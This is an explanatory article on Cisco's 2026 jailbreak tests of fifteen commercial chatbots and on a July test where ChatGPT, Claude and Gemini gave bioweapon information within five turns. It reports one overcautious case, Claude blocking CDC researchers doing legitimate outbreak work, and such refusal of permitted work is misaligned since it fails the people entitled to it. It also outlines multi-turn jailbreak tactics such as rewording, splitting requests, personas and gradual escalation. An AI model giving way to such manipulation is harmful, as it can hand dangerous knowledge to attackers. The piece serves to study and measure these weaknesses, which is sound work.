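# Cisco's 2026 jailbreak tests of major chatbots: results for each model and what they show about bioweapon queries

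## What Cisco published and where the 88% figure comes from

The 88% attack success rate that the press linked to bioweapon queries in July 2026 comes from a test of general harmful requests. Cisco, an American networking and security company, had published the test two months earlier. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), by Cisco researchers Nicholas Conley and Amy Chang, reports results for 15 commercial AI models. The highest rate, 88.30%, is for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when it runs without its reasoning mode and the attacker can continue the conversation.

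In a separate exercise, which the Wall Street Journal made public in July, Cisco tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with queries about biological weapons and got past the safeguards of all three within five conversational turns. Cisco's May report, blog summary and leaderboard data contain no success rate for bioweapon queries on any model.

### Jailbreaks, turns and success rates

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a bomb threat or a phishing campaign. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model give an answer that its safety rules should block. Testers try many jailbreaks on the same model and report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that they score as achieving the attacker's goal. For example, Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single messages to each model. About 44 of them worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an ASR of 2.19%.

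Those messages formed the single-turn test, in which the attacker sends one message and the model replies once. In a multi-turn test, the attacker holds a conversation and can adapt each message to the replies so far. The attacker can continue after a refusal by rewording the request, breaking it into harmless-looking parts, taking on a persona, or moving towards the goal in small steps. Conley and Chang counted 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, or about 466 per model. The 88.30% figure is a multi-turn rate. Single-turn attacks on the same Grok model succeeded 34.15% of the time.

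The gap is a model's multi-turn ASR minus its single-turn ASR, in percentage points. For Grok without reasoning, it is 88.30 − 34.15, or +54.15 points. A negative gap means that the model resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. Conley and Chang suggest that anyone deploying a model should review it by hand if the gap exceeds 15 points in either direction, as it does for eight of the 15 models they tested.

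They ran both tests because most well-known safety benchmarks use only single messages. HarmBench tests 510 harmful behaviours this way, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses more than 43,000 single-message prompts. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that real attackers do not stop at the first refusal, so a single-turn score doesn't measure what happens when they keep trying.

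All the rates in the May report are for base models, which here means the models developers reach through a programming interface, without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds. The 88.30% therefore does not measure the Grok chatbot that the public uses. It also does not measure the share of conversations that would have led to real harm, because it counts whatever Cisco scored as a success.

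### From the May report to the July headlines

The same Cisco team had published a similar study in November 2025, testing eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Cisco's later blog summary, the multi-turn attack success rate reached 92.78% against Mistral Large-2, so 88.30% is not the highest rate the team has reported. By the spring of 2026, Cisco also had a public leaderboard that ranks models by their resistance to attack. Claude models held seven of the top ten places in its early standings, according to Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*.

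The report on the 15 commercial models followed on 27 May 2026. The trade press covered it as a finding about long conversations. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), published the same day, gave the multi-turn range as 7.9% to 88.3%, and Cybersecurity Dive rounded it to 8% to 88%. Help Net Security's account does not mention biological weapons.

In July, the Wall Street Journal published an article on chatbots and biological weapons that covered Cisco's test among other things. The Journal also reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT and similar models about pathogens, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated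 26 July, so the Journal's article had probably appeared by then. Two technology sites covered the story on 27 July, Digital Trends in Vivek's *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (2026) and The Next Web in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The details of the July test given here come from outlets that summarised the Journal's article, not from the article itself.

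### How the two results became one

The Next Web's headline follows its words about bioweapon queries with "Attack success rates hit 88%", so a reader will take 88% as the success rate for those queries. The article's opening paragraph gives the same impression. It starts with the test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, moves to a remark by Chang that no model can withstand a sufficiently persistent user, and then adds that "the team" tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with success rates from 8% to 88%. The paragraph leaves out that these rates come from a different test two months before.

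That sentence almost certainly comes from Conley and Chang's results. In May, they tested 15 models from the same five companies, and the models' multi-turn rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Rounded to whole numbers, the range is 8% to 88%, which is how Cybersecurity Dive had already reported it in May.

The lowest and highest rates in the range also come from companies outside the July test, which The Next Web describes as covering the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 7.89% rate is for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and the 88.30% rate is for an xAI model. The May rates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models ran from 11.16% to 73.35%, and even these cover requests of every kind.

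Cisco could conceivably have repeated all its tests with bioweapon queries alone and got the same range, but nothing it has published suggests this. It is less clear who first presented the two results together. The Journal may have quoted the May range as background, in which case The Next Web repeated the pairing and stated the connection more strongly in its headline.

The May rates are a poor guide to how the models handle bioweapon requests because they cover so many kinds of harmful request. A data file from Cisco's leaderboard, stored in August 2026, lists 96 content categories (subjects of harmful requests) for multi-turn attacks. They include biological weapons, murder and nuclear threats, but also film piracy, plagiarism, vulgar language and workplace bias. The file gives no rates. In the May test, most categories received five attacks per model. If biological weapons were one of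 those categories, they made up about 1% of the attacks behind each model's score.

Conley and Chang give rates for some categories, pooled across all 15 models. Among categories with at least 50 attacks, the rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. They give no figure for biological weapons. If that category was included and had at least 50 attacks, its pooled rate was somewhere in that range. The range is far too wide to be a useful estimate, but it would rule out 88% as the rate for bioweapon queries across the 15 models.

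Chang seems to have presented the 88% figure herself at VB Transform 2026, a conference run by the technology outlet VentureBeat. The evidence is second-hand and comes from what looks like a VentureBeat article, *Multi-turn attacks broke AI models 88% of the time*, on an unrelated website, startup-kit-arabic.lovable.app. No version has turned up on VentureBeat's own site. According to the text, Chang was on a panel about the security of AI agents. It cites the May report's 6,986 attacks and 15 models without linking them to biological weapons. Its title wrongly presents one model's worst result as a rate for AI models in general. The unweighted average of the 15 multi-turn rates is 27.5%, and the median is 16.20%.

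### The rates for all 15 models

The table is sorted from highest to lowest multi-turn ASR. "Derived" marks a single-turn rate that follows exactly from Cisco's published figures, and "about" marks an estimate.

| Model | Company | Multi-turn ASR | Single-turn ASR | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 88.30% | 34.15% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 73.35% | 18.10% | +55.25 |
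| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 43.47% | 23.98% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 30.85% | 64.91% (derived) | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 28.87% | 63.61% (derived) | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 24.68% | 2.74% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23.50% | 4.74% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 16.20% | 3.64% | +12.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.53% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 13.36% | | |
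| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 12.97% | about 2.6% | about +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 12.61% | about 9.6% | about +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 12.18% | about 9.6% | about +2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.16% | 2.19% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 7.89% | 34.05% | −26.16 |

Two models have much higher rates than the rest. Grok with its reasoning mode on is third, at about half its rate with reasoning off, and the other twelve entries are all under 31%. Cisco counts the two Grok settings as two of its 15 models, although they are the same model.

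All the multi-turn rates and most of the single-turn rates come directly from Cisco. For Nova Lite and Nova Micro, Conley and Chang state the gap between the two rates, and the single-turn rate can be calculated from it. Nova Lite had a multi-turn ASR of 28.87% and a gap of −34.74 points, so its single-turn ASR was 28.87 + 34.74 = 63.61%. The same calculation gives 64.91% for Nova Micro, which is the top of the single-turn range that Conley and Chang report for the 15 models. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a press article reposted on longform.social, and it matches one end of the published range for Claude models, 2.19% to 3.64%.

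The three estimates are based on Cisco's leaderboard, where a model's combined score is the simple average of its resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Resistance is 100 minus the ASR, so a model with combined score C and multi-turn ASR M has a single-turn ASR of 200 − 2C − M. Shvartsman recorded a combined score of 92.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives 200 − 184.4 − 12.97, or about 2.6%. GPT-5.4 Mini (89.1) and GPT-5.4 Nano (88.9) both come out at about 9.6%.

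This method works only if the leaderboard and the May report use the same results, which they appear to do for the models that can be compared. Shvartsman listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 97.8 for single messages and 88.8 for conversations, which match 100 minus the May rates of 2.19% and 11.16%, after rounding. GPT-5.4's scores match in the same way. Rounding in the combined score can shift each estimate by about a tenth of a point.

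No source gives an exact single-turn rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their cells are empty. Since both rates fall within the Claude range of 2.19% to 3.64%, the gap must be between 9.9 and 11.3 points for Haiku 4.5 and between 9.7 and 11.2 points for Sonnet 4.6.

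## How Cisco ran the attacks and decided that one had succeeded

The single-turn test used 30,090 messages across the 15 models, and Conley and Chang count each message as one attempt. The multi-turn attacks took place in 1,456 conversations. Each model faced about 466 of these attacks, spread over about 97 conversations.

According to Cisco's blog summary, the team tested every model with the same software and the same banks of prompts, so the single-turn comparison between models is fairly well controlled. The multi-turn comparison is less so, because the attacker adapts to each reply. Two conversations with the same goal and opening can diverge after the first message, and one model may face a better attack than another.

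Conley and Chang reanalyzed a fixed snapshot of attack records that Cisco's team already held. Some of the records were at least two months old when the report came out, since the matching leaderboard scores that Shvartsman recorded date from March. Conley and Chang warn that the models' ranking could change with a fresh run, more attacks or an update to a model.

Each single-turn prompt in the records has one label for its procedure, the template it uses to manipulate the model (impersonation or paraphrase, for example), and another for its content type, such as hate speech. Each multi-turn attack has labels for its strategy family and its content category. Conley and Chang calculate a label's success rate by dividing all the successes under it by all the attempts under it.

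A model's overall attack success rate depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. Prompts that used the "Imposter AI" procedure succeeded 37.50% of the time across the 15 models, more than 14 percentage points above the tenth-ranked procedure. If Cisco had included twice as many of these prompts, most single-turn rates would probably have been higher, even with the same models.

### How the team chose the prompts

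Conley and Chang write that Cisco's team built the prompt banks to combine broad coverage with prompts that had a high success rate. The banks are not a sample of what real users type. For sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm, the team deliberately included difficult prompts to strain the safeguards. Conley and Chang therefore caution against reading a high rate on those subjects as an estimate of how often such incidents really happen.

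This choice is sensible for a stress test. If nearly all the prompts were crude requests that current models refuse, most models would score close to zero and the test would hardly separate them. But an ASR of 12% on such a prompt bank does not mean that 12% of malicious users would succeed, because someone who types a blunt request would probably fail more often than these prompts do.

A skilled attacker might do better than the bank. Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models cites work by Milad Nasr and others on defences against jailbreaks. Fixed single-turn attacks often had success rates near zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

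Conley and Chang do not say which models the high-success prompts had worked on, which could affect the ranking. Prompts that had worked on one developer's older models might also work better on its newer models than on a rival's. If a developer had trained its models against well-known jailbreaks, they would look more resistant in this test than they would against new jailbreaks.

They do name two other possible biases. The banks may contain too many kinds of request that are easy to write as prompts, and too few cases where a failure develops over a long period, involves tools or depends on a lot of context. The test largely doesn't cover a person who works on a harmful project for weeks with documents and software available.

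The method of selecting prompts seems to have changed since the earlier study. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single messages to each of eight open-weight models. They picked the messages at random from a proprietary database, while keeping a balance across types of threat and technique. They recommended that future work use a larger sample and give more weight to techniques that had already succeeded. The May bank has nearly twice as many prompts and favours effective ones, so the team may have followed this recommendation. If so, the single-turn rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, and a difference between them is weak evidence of whether open-weight or commercial models are safer.

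### Base models and finished products

A finished chatbot gives its base model instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. An attack that works on the base model can fail on the chatbot because a filter blocks the reply. Conley and Chang give no rates for the same attacks with filters switched on, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails (added protections) reduce risk without eliminating it, and that the base model "sets the floor on what any production system can achieve". This is true if the developer only adds protection, but a finished product can also be easier to attack than its base model, for instance if the developer tells it in the system prompt to play a character, or if it reads web pages that an attacker has written. It is reasonable to expect lower rates than those in the table for a mainstream chatbot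 with filters, but the May data can't confirm this.

The base models may also have had outside protection. In the post that launched Cisco's leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note that some cloud providers run built-in filters that customers cannot switch off, so a model's score may partly reflect the provider's filter. The leaderboard and the May report appear to share data, so this probably applies to the report's 15 rates too. The effect would be uneven, because a filter would lower the ASR only of the models behind it. Conley and Chang do not say which provider they used for each model.

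### The yes-or-no flag

Cisco recorded each attempt as a success or a failure, depending on whether it met the attacker's objective under the definition used in its evaluation. In the single-turn data, a field called Pass is 1 if the model withstood the attack and 0 if the attack succeeded. The multi-turn data has a success flag instead.

Conley and Chang used the existing flags without rechecking them. They don't spell out the definition of success, and they treat the labelling process as outside the scope of their report. They mention that the process has a "mix of automated versus human review steps" but don't say how much of the work people did. They also don't report inter-rater reliability, which measures how often different reviewers agree on the same reply. They tell readers to treat ASR as a rate under Cisco's labelling rules, "not as an absolute ground-truth harm rate".

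The flag also doesn't record how good or how dangerous an answer was, and the text of the May report doesn't grade successful replies for accuracy, completeness or practical danger. For example, a model might answer one request for dangerous instructions with vague and partly wrong text, and another with a complete and correct procedure. If the scorer decides that both replies met the attacker's objective, each counts as one success.

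How much a yes-or-no verdict leaves out depends on the request. For hate speech and profanity, the safety rules forbid the text itself, so the verdict leaves out fairly little. Hate speech (27.53%) and profanity (26.46%) had the highest single-turn success rates of any content type. The danger of technical instructions depends largely on whether they would work and whether the reader could have found them elsewhere, and Conley and Chang's success rates don't measure either.

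### The scorer in the November study

In the November 2025 study, Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, both to write the attacker's messages in the multi-turn test and to judge whether the replies were harmful.

Cisco defined failure broadly. A model failed if it broke its intended safety rules by producing harmful or inappropriate content, revealing information that should stay private, such as its system prompt, or getting round restrictions meant to prevent misuse. It passed if it refused, turned the request into a harmless one or otherwise kept within its limits. In the multi-turn test, an attack succeeded if the conversation achieved the malicious goal.

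Chang and colleagues argue that giving both jobs to GPT-3.5 Turbo made the assessment objective and automated. Using a single fixed scorer improves consistency, but that scorer can make the same mistake every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo is much weaker than the commercial models in the May report and would be a poor judge of whether their technical answers were correct. Chang and colleagues warn in a disclaimer that their results may include false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the test may give different results.

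Separately, a weak attacker would tend to make the rates too low. Conley and Chang cite GALA, a more sophisticated automated attacker that achieved success rates above 90% within five turns against the models its developers sampled. An ASR therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a better attacker could get a higher rate from the same model.

It is unknown whether GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored the May attacks. Cisco presents the May report as an extension of the November study, but Conley and Chang do not name an attacker model or a scorer. They also mention human review, whereas the November paper describes only automated scoring. In the leaderboard's launch post, Sambamoorthy and colleagues do not name a scorer either, though they write that the site's methodology page covers data sources, evaluation criteria and quality assurance.

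False positives would matter most for the models with the lowest rates. If a scorer wrongly marked 2% of safe replies as successes, it would record about 40 false successes in 2,006 messages. Cisco recorded about 44 successes in total for Claude Opus 4.5, so nearly all of them could be errors. The same error rate would account for only about a quarter of a percentage point of Grok's 88.30%.

If the scorer missed real successes, the published rates would be too low, and the highest rates would be off by the most percentage points. If it missed one real success in ten and made no other mistakes, Grok's true rate would be about 98%, while Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn rate would rise only from 2.19% to 2.43%. Without an error rate for the scorer, nobody can correct the published figures in either direction.

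### What counts as one attack

The multi-turn data contain about 4.8 attacks per conversation, and Conley and Chang divide by the number of attacks to calculate the multi-turn ASR. They do not explain how an attack relates to a conversation. An attack could be a whole attempt to reach a goal over several turns, or one attacker message and the model's reply within such an attempt.

In the multi-turn test, an attack seems to mean a whole conversation rather than a single exchange. Cisco describes each attack as "an interactive attempt in which an attacker can adapt across turns", and an attacker needs more than one exchange to adapt.

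Cisco's description of the scoring, however, suggests that each record is a single exchange. Cisco writes that the success flags are on "attacker-response records", which sounds like one message and its reply. It is also more natural to speak of several exchanges in one conversation than of several whole attempts. The average length of 4.8 fits reasonably well too, since it is just below the 5 to 10 turns that conversations averaged in the November study.

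The design of the November study makes the whole attempt the more likely unit. Chang and colleagues defined 96 malicious goals and applied five strategies to each, which would give 480 attempts per model. They report 499 conversations "across all models", but this is probably the number for each model, because an even split between eight models would give about 62 each, and Mistral Large-2's rate of 92.78% requires at least 97 attempts.

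The May data average about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model, close to November's 480 planned attempts and 96 goals. A simple explanation is that each "conversation" groups the attacks on one goal, with about one attack for each of the five strategies, and that each attack is a whole attempt. This would also fit the five attacks per model in most content categories.

The other reading could produce the same totals if the team held one conversation of about five exchanges for each goal. But then it would have tried only one strategy per goal, and each strategy's rate for a given model would be based on about 19 conversations. Conley and Chang describe the results for each strategy as well supported and relatively stable, which doesn't fit well with so few conversations. The whole attempt is therefore the better reading, though this assumes that the May test kept the November layout.

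The meaning of a rate depends on whether an attack is a whole attempt or one exchange. If it is a whole attempt, a multi-turn ASR of 12% means that about 56 of 466 attempts reached their goal. If it is one exchange, 12% of the exchanges succeeded, and the share of conversations with at least one success is probably higher. With 4.8 exchanges per conversation, that share could range from about 12%, if the successes all fall in the same few conversations, to about 58% (4.8 × 12%), if no conversation contains more than one. It would be about 46% (1 − 0.88^4.8) if each exchange succeeded or failed independently.

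Similar arithmetic applies if a conversation is a group of whole attempts at one goal. The 12% is then the success rate for a single attempt with a single strategy, and an attacker who tried every strategy in turn would achieve between about 12% and 58% of the goals. On both readings, the published ASR probably understates how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

Conley and Chang list turn depth among the things they analysed, but they do not give the average or maximum number of turns in an attack. They cite a study by Singhania and colleagues in which vulnerability was 71% higher after five turns than after one. The same model could therefore also have quite different attack success rates depending on whether testers stopped after three turns or continued for fifteen.

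### How precise the rates are

Even with perfect scoring, a rate from 466 attacks would be slightly off by chance. Conley and Chang express this with a half-width, the margin on either side of the measured rate that makes up an approximate 95% confidence interval. They use the standard approximation for a proportion:

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the ASR as a fraction and n is the number of attempts. For Amazon's Nova Lite in the single-turn test, p is 0.6361 and n is 2,006, which gives a margin of ±2.11 points, the largest of the 15 models in that test. The margin is widest for rates near 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%, so Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn rate of 2.19% has a margin of about ±0.6 points.

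The multi-turn rates are less precise because there were fewer attacks. For a rate of 12% across 466 attacks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 466) ≈ 0.0295, or about ±3 percentage points. The interval runs from roughly 9% to 15%, so several neighbouring models in the table are hard to tell apart.

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, which is doubtful because each conversation contains about five of them. If those five share a goal, the success of one makes the others more likely to succeed. In the extreme case, all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, and the 466 attacks provide only as much information as 97 independent attacks. With n = 97, the half-width for a rate of 12% is about 6.5 points, so the interval runs from about 5.5% to 18.5%.

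The real figure is probably less extreme. Of the 75 attacks in the murder category, 46 succeeded. If each of the 15 models faced five of these attacks in one conversation, at least one conversation must have had mixed results, because 46 is not a multiple of five.

Statisticians handle such partial dependence by replacing n with a smaller effective sample, n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (identical results). With m = 4.8 and a moderate ρ of 0.3, the 466 attacks are equivalent to about 218 independent ones, and the half-width is about ±4.3 points. Cisco has the conversation-level records needed to estimate ρ, but Conley and Chang do not report it. They acknowledge that their half-widths may understate the uncertainty, especially for small groups of attacks, but do not mention dependence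 between attacks as a reason.

The half-widths also account only for chance variation. If the scorer is biased or the prompts favour one developer's models, running more attacks of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

Small groups of prompts are a problem for one of the report's recommendations. Conley and Chang suggest that a company could hold back a new release if its ASR rises by more than 3 points on any of the three most successful procedures or content types. They chose 3 points because it is above the largest single-turn half-width, ±2.11. But that half-width is for the full set of 2,006 prompts, and each procedure accounts for only some of them. In the November study, 21 of the 1,024 prompts sent to each model used the technique that Chang and colleagues call "Complex Jailbreak". With 21 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the half-width is about ±20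 points, so a 3-point change could easily be due to chance.

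## The July test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on biological weapons

In the July test, Cisco researchers needed no more than five turns each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to get information about biological weapons that the chatbots' safeguards should have blocked. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats and security, said that no model is completely safe from a persistent enough user. Both points come from The Next Web's summary of the Wall Street Journal's article, and little else about the test is public.

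Cisco does not appear to have published anything about the test. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the Journal's article to 25 July, repeats the finding without naming Cisco, and gives the number of turns as "about five". The test was probably a small part of the article, since two other summaries omit it: Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) and The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

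### What the accounts leave out

None of these accounts gives:

- the versions of the three chatbots, or whether Cisco used the public apps or the programming interfaces
- the number of conversations Cisco tried with each chatbot
- the number that failed, and therefore any success rate
- the rule by which Cisco judged an answer harmful
- whether anyone with expertise in biology checked the answers for accuracy

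The names of the chatbots don't identify the models tested, which matters because a bypass of an older model with weaker safeguards would be less worrying than a bypass of the newest one. The OpenAI models in the May report were GPT-5.2 and three versions of GPT-5.4, but by late July the company's latest family was GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder, OpenAI rated GPT-5's biological risk as high in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 has a "High" rating and additional safeguards.

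If Cisco tested the models through their public apps, it got past the developers' filters as well as the models' own training. If it used the programming interfaces, the result may apply only to the base models, as in the May report.

The accounts differ on what the chatbots revealed. The Next Web describes it as "information about biological weapons", which could mean anything from textbook material to a working procedure. The headline of Vivek's article in Digital Trends uses the phrase "bioweapon recipes", a much stronger claim. Without the scoring rule, readers cannot tell which description is more accurate.

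Chatbots can also refuse to give information that isn't dangerous. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak. Some answers that testers get by bypassing safeguards may therefore be harmless. A tester who counts every answer that the chatbot should have refused will record more successes than one who counts only answers that would help an attacker.

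Specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed conversations in which ordinary users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and judged some of the replies "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's article as quoted by Pearl. OpenAI told the Journal that most of these queries concerned poisons. The review did not assess the accuracy of the answers that Cisco obtained.

Earlier reporting shows why such a check is necessary. In April 2026, the New York Times described more than a dozen exchanges in which leading models gave researchers dangerous biological guidance, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. One answer was several thousand words long and resembled a step-by-step protocol, but experts found technical inaccuracies in it, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. A non-specialist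 or automated scorer could easily have counted it as a complete success.

No reply from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to Cisco's test has been found. OpenAI told the Journal in a general response that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information. Pearl reports this response in connection with the users' queries, not Cisco's test.

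The developers replied more specifically to the April reporting. According to GNET, they said that many of the tests had used older models, that newer models would refuse some of the most serious prompts, and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. The companies might say the same about Cisco's test. The first two claims would be easy to check if Cisco named the model versions it tested, but checking the third would require experts to assess the answers.

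### What a success on each chatbot establishes

A single success shows that a bypass is possible, however many other attempts fail. If Cisco's scoring was sound, at least one version of each chatbot gave an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. The result is plausible because OpenAI's internal testing had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, as The Next Web reports.

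Getting past each chatbot's safeguards at least once doesn't show which chatbot is safest, because the same result could come from very different success rates. Suppose each conversation has a 5% chance of getting past one chatbot's safeguards and a 60% chance of getting past another's. If researchers hold 50 independent conversations with each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, for the first chatbot and practically 100% for the second. A news report would probably say that both had failed, although each conversation with the second is 12 times as likely to succeed.

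The number of attempts is the most important missing detail. The Journal's finding, as the other outlets summarise it, is compatible with one success in a single attempt or one in 100. The exact 95% interval for the true success rate would be 2.5% to 100% in the first case and about 0.03% to 5.4% in the second.

The five-turn figure doesn't show how the chatbots rank either. Five might be the number of turns needed to jailbreak the most resistant of the three, a limit Cisco set in advance for every conversation, or the length of the quickest successes after many longer failures. To tell whether one chatbot resisted longer than another, readers would need the number of turns in each attempt, including the failed ones.

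Chang's statement is about all models, not just the three chatbots. It is easy to defend if every attempt has some chance of success, however small, because a user who keeps trying will eventually succeed. The May results fit this, since none of the 15 models had a multi-turn ASR of zero. But those attacks covered many kinds of requests, and a model that sometimes complies with requests involving plagiarism or profanity might still refuse every bioweapon request in the test.

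It is also unclear from the statement how persistent an attacker would need to be. Five turns take very little effort, but a bypass that took thousands of conversations would be much harder to carry out, particularly on a service that monitors for misuse. According to Pearl, OpenAI banned the users whose queries the Journal described. A ban doesn't make the model more resistant, and a determined user can open another account, but it makes repeated attempts slower and riskier.

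### Why the May report cannot supply the missing rates

The text of the May report does not mention a bioweapon category. Even if the attacks included one, the test was too small to give a useful rate for one model on one subject.

Most combinations of a model and a content category had five attacks, so one different outcome would change the measured rate by 20 percentage points.

Suppose that a model withstands all five attacks in a category. Its measured rate is 0%, and the formula that Conley and Chang use for their half-widths gives 1.96 × √(0 × 1/5) = 0, as if five attempts had settled the matter. The exact method instead looks for the highest true rate p at which five failures in a row would still have a 2.5% chance:

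(1 − p)^5 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.52

A result of 0 successes in 5 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 52%. The other possible results are just as imprecise.

| Successes in five attacks | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
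| 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

Comparisons between models are no more reliable. If three of ten attacks succeeded across two equally vulnerable models, all three would fall on the same model about one time in six, making it look far more vulnerable than the other. With 15 models and dozens of categories, chance alone would produce many such differences. A tester would need 72 attacks on that subject to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 5% for a model with no successful attacks.

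The intervals also assume that the five attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each attack uses a different strategy, as the design of the November study suggests, a measured rate of 20% could mean that each strategy works about one time in five, or that one strategy works every time and the other four never do. The second possibility is worse, since an attacker who discovers the right strategy can reuse it. Conley and Chang similarly warn that a category with a moderate overall rate can still be high-risk under one strategy.

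Across all 15 models, most categories had about 75 attacks, enough for a rough success rate. Attacks involving bomb threats succeeded 3.70% of the time (2 of 54), and those involving murder succeeded 61.33% of the time (46 of 75). Chance cannot plausibly explain the whole difference. If every category's true rate were the 15-model average of 27.5%, 75 attacks would produce about 21 successes, give or take about eight, but murder had 46.

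The seriousness of a subject doesn't predict its rate either. Murder is at the high end of the range and bomb threats are at the low end, though both concern violence. Other categories with high rates include "forest-exploitation" (50.67%), branded content (48.00%) and prompt extraction (41.33%), in which the attacker tries to make the model reveal its hidden instructions. The rate for biological weapons therefore can't be inferred from how seriously developers take them or from the high rate for murder.

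For the same reason, a model's overall multi-turn ASR does not predict its rate for bioweapon requests. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, had an overall rate of 12.18% across roughly 466 attacks. If five of those attacks concerned biological weapons, the overall rate would be only about 1.1 percentage points (5/466) higher if all five succeeded than if none did.

A model could plausibly do better or worse on biological weapons than on the average subject. Developers have added safeguards specifically for biology, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, and probably put less effort into stopping requests for branded content. But dangerous biological questions can resemble ordinary research, and a developer that refuses too many of them will lose legitimate users. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder.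 The balance between these effects may well differ between developers, so the models could rank differently on bioweapon requests than they did in the May table.

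## Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro: the highest success rates

In the May report, multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and 73.35% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. None of the other 13 entries had a multi-turn success rate above 50%.

### Grok with reasoning off and on

A model with a reasoning setting can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which often improves the answer on hard problems but takes longer. VentureBeat reported that xAI offered Grok 4.1 Fast to developers under two names, one for complex work and one for very fast responses. The second skips the intermediate steps, according to *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. Microsoft recommends it for jobs such as customer support and high-volume requests.

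Help Net Security calls the non-reasoning setting the default, but Conley and Chang do not. Developers chose either version by name. People who use a product built on Grok usually can't tell which version the developer chose.

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 34.15% (685 of 2,006) | 23.98% (481 of 2,006) | −10.17 ± 2.8 |
| Multi-turn | 88.30% (about 411 of 466) | 43.47% (about 203 of 466) | −44.83 ± 5.4 |

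The margins in the last column combine the half-widths of the two rates. For the multi-turn test, that is √(2.9² + 4.5²) ≈ 5.4 points. Even if each conversation provided only one independent observation, the margin would be about ±12 points and the difference would still exceed 30 points, so chance does not explain it.

The two Grok results come from the same model, and Cisco used the same testing software and prompt bank for both. Conley and Chang call this the cleanest comparison within a model family in their results. Grok and Gemini differ in their training and in their developers' rules about what to refuse, and these differences could affect their success rates.

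However, Conley and Chang report results with reasoning on and off for only one model, so reasoning might protect other models less or make them easier to attack.

They also didn't test why the rates differed, and describe their design as "comparative rather than causal". The intermediate steps may give the model a chance to work out where a conversation is heading before it answers. xAI's safety training may also have worked better on the reasoning version.

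If Cisco reached both versions through Microsoft, a built-in safety prompt might also account for some of the difference between them. Microsoft runs Grok 4.1 with a safety prompt that customers can't switch off, according to its *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*. Its page for the non-reasoning version mentions no such prompt and says customers must add safety messages themselves.

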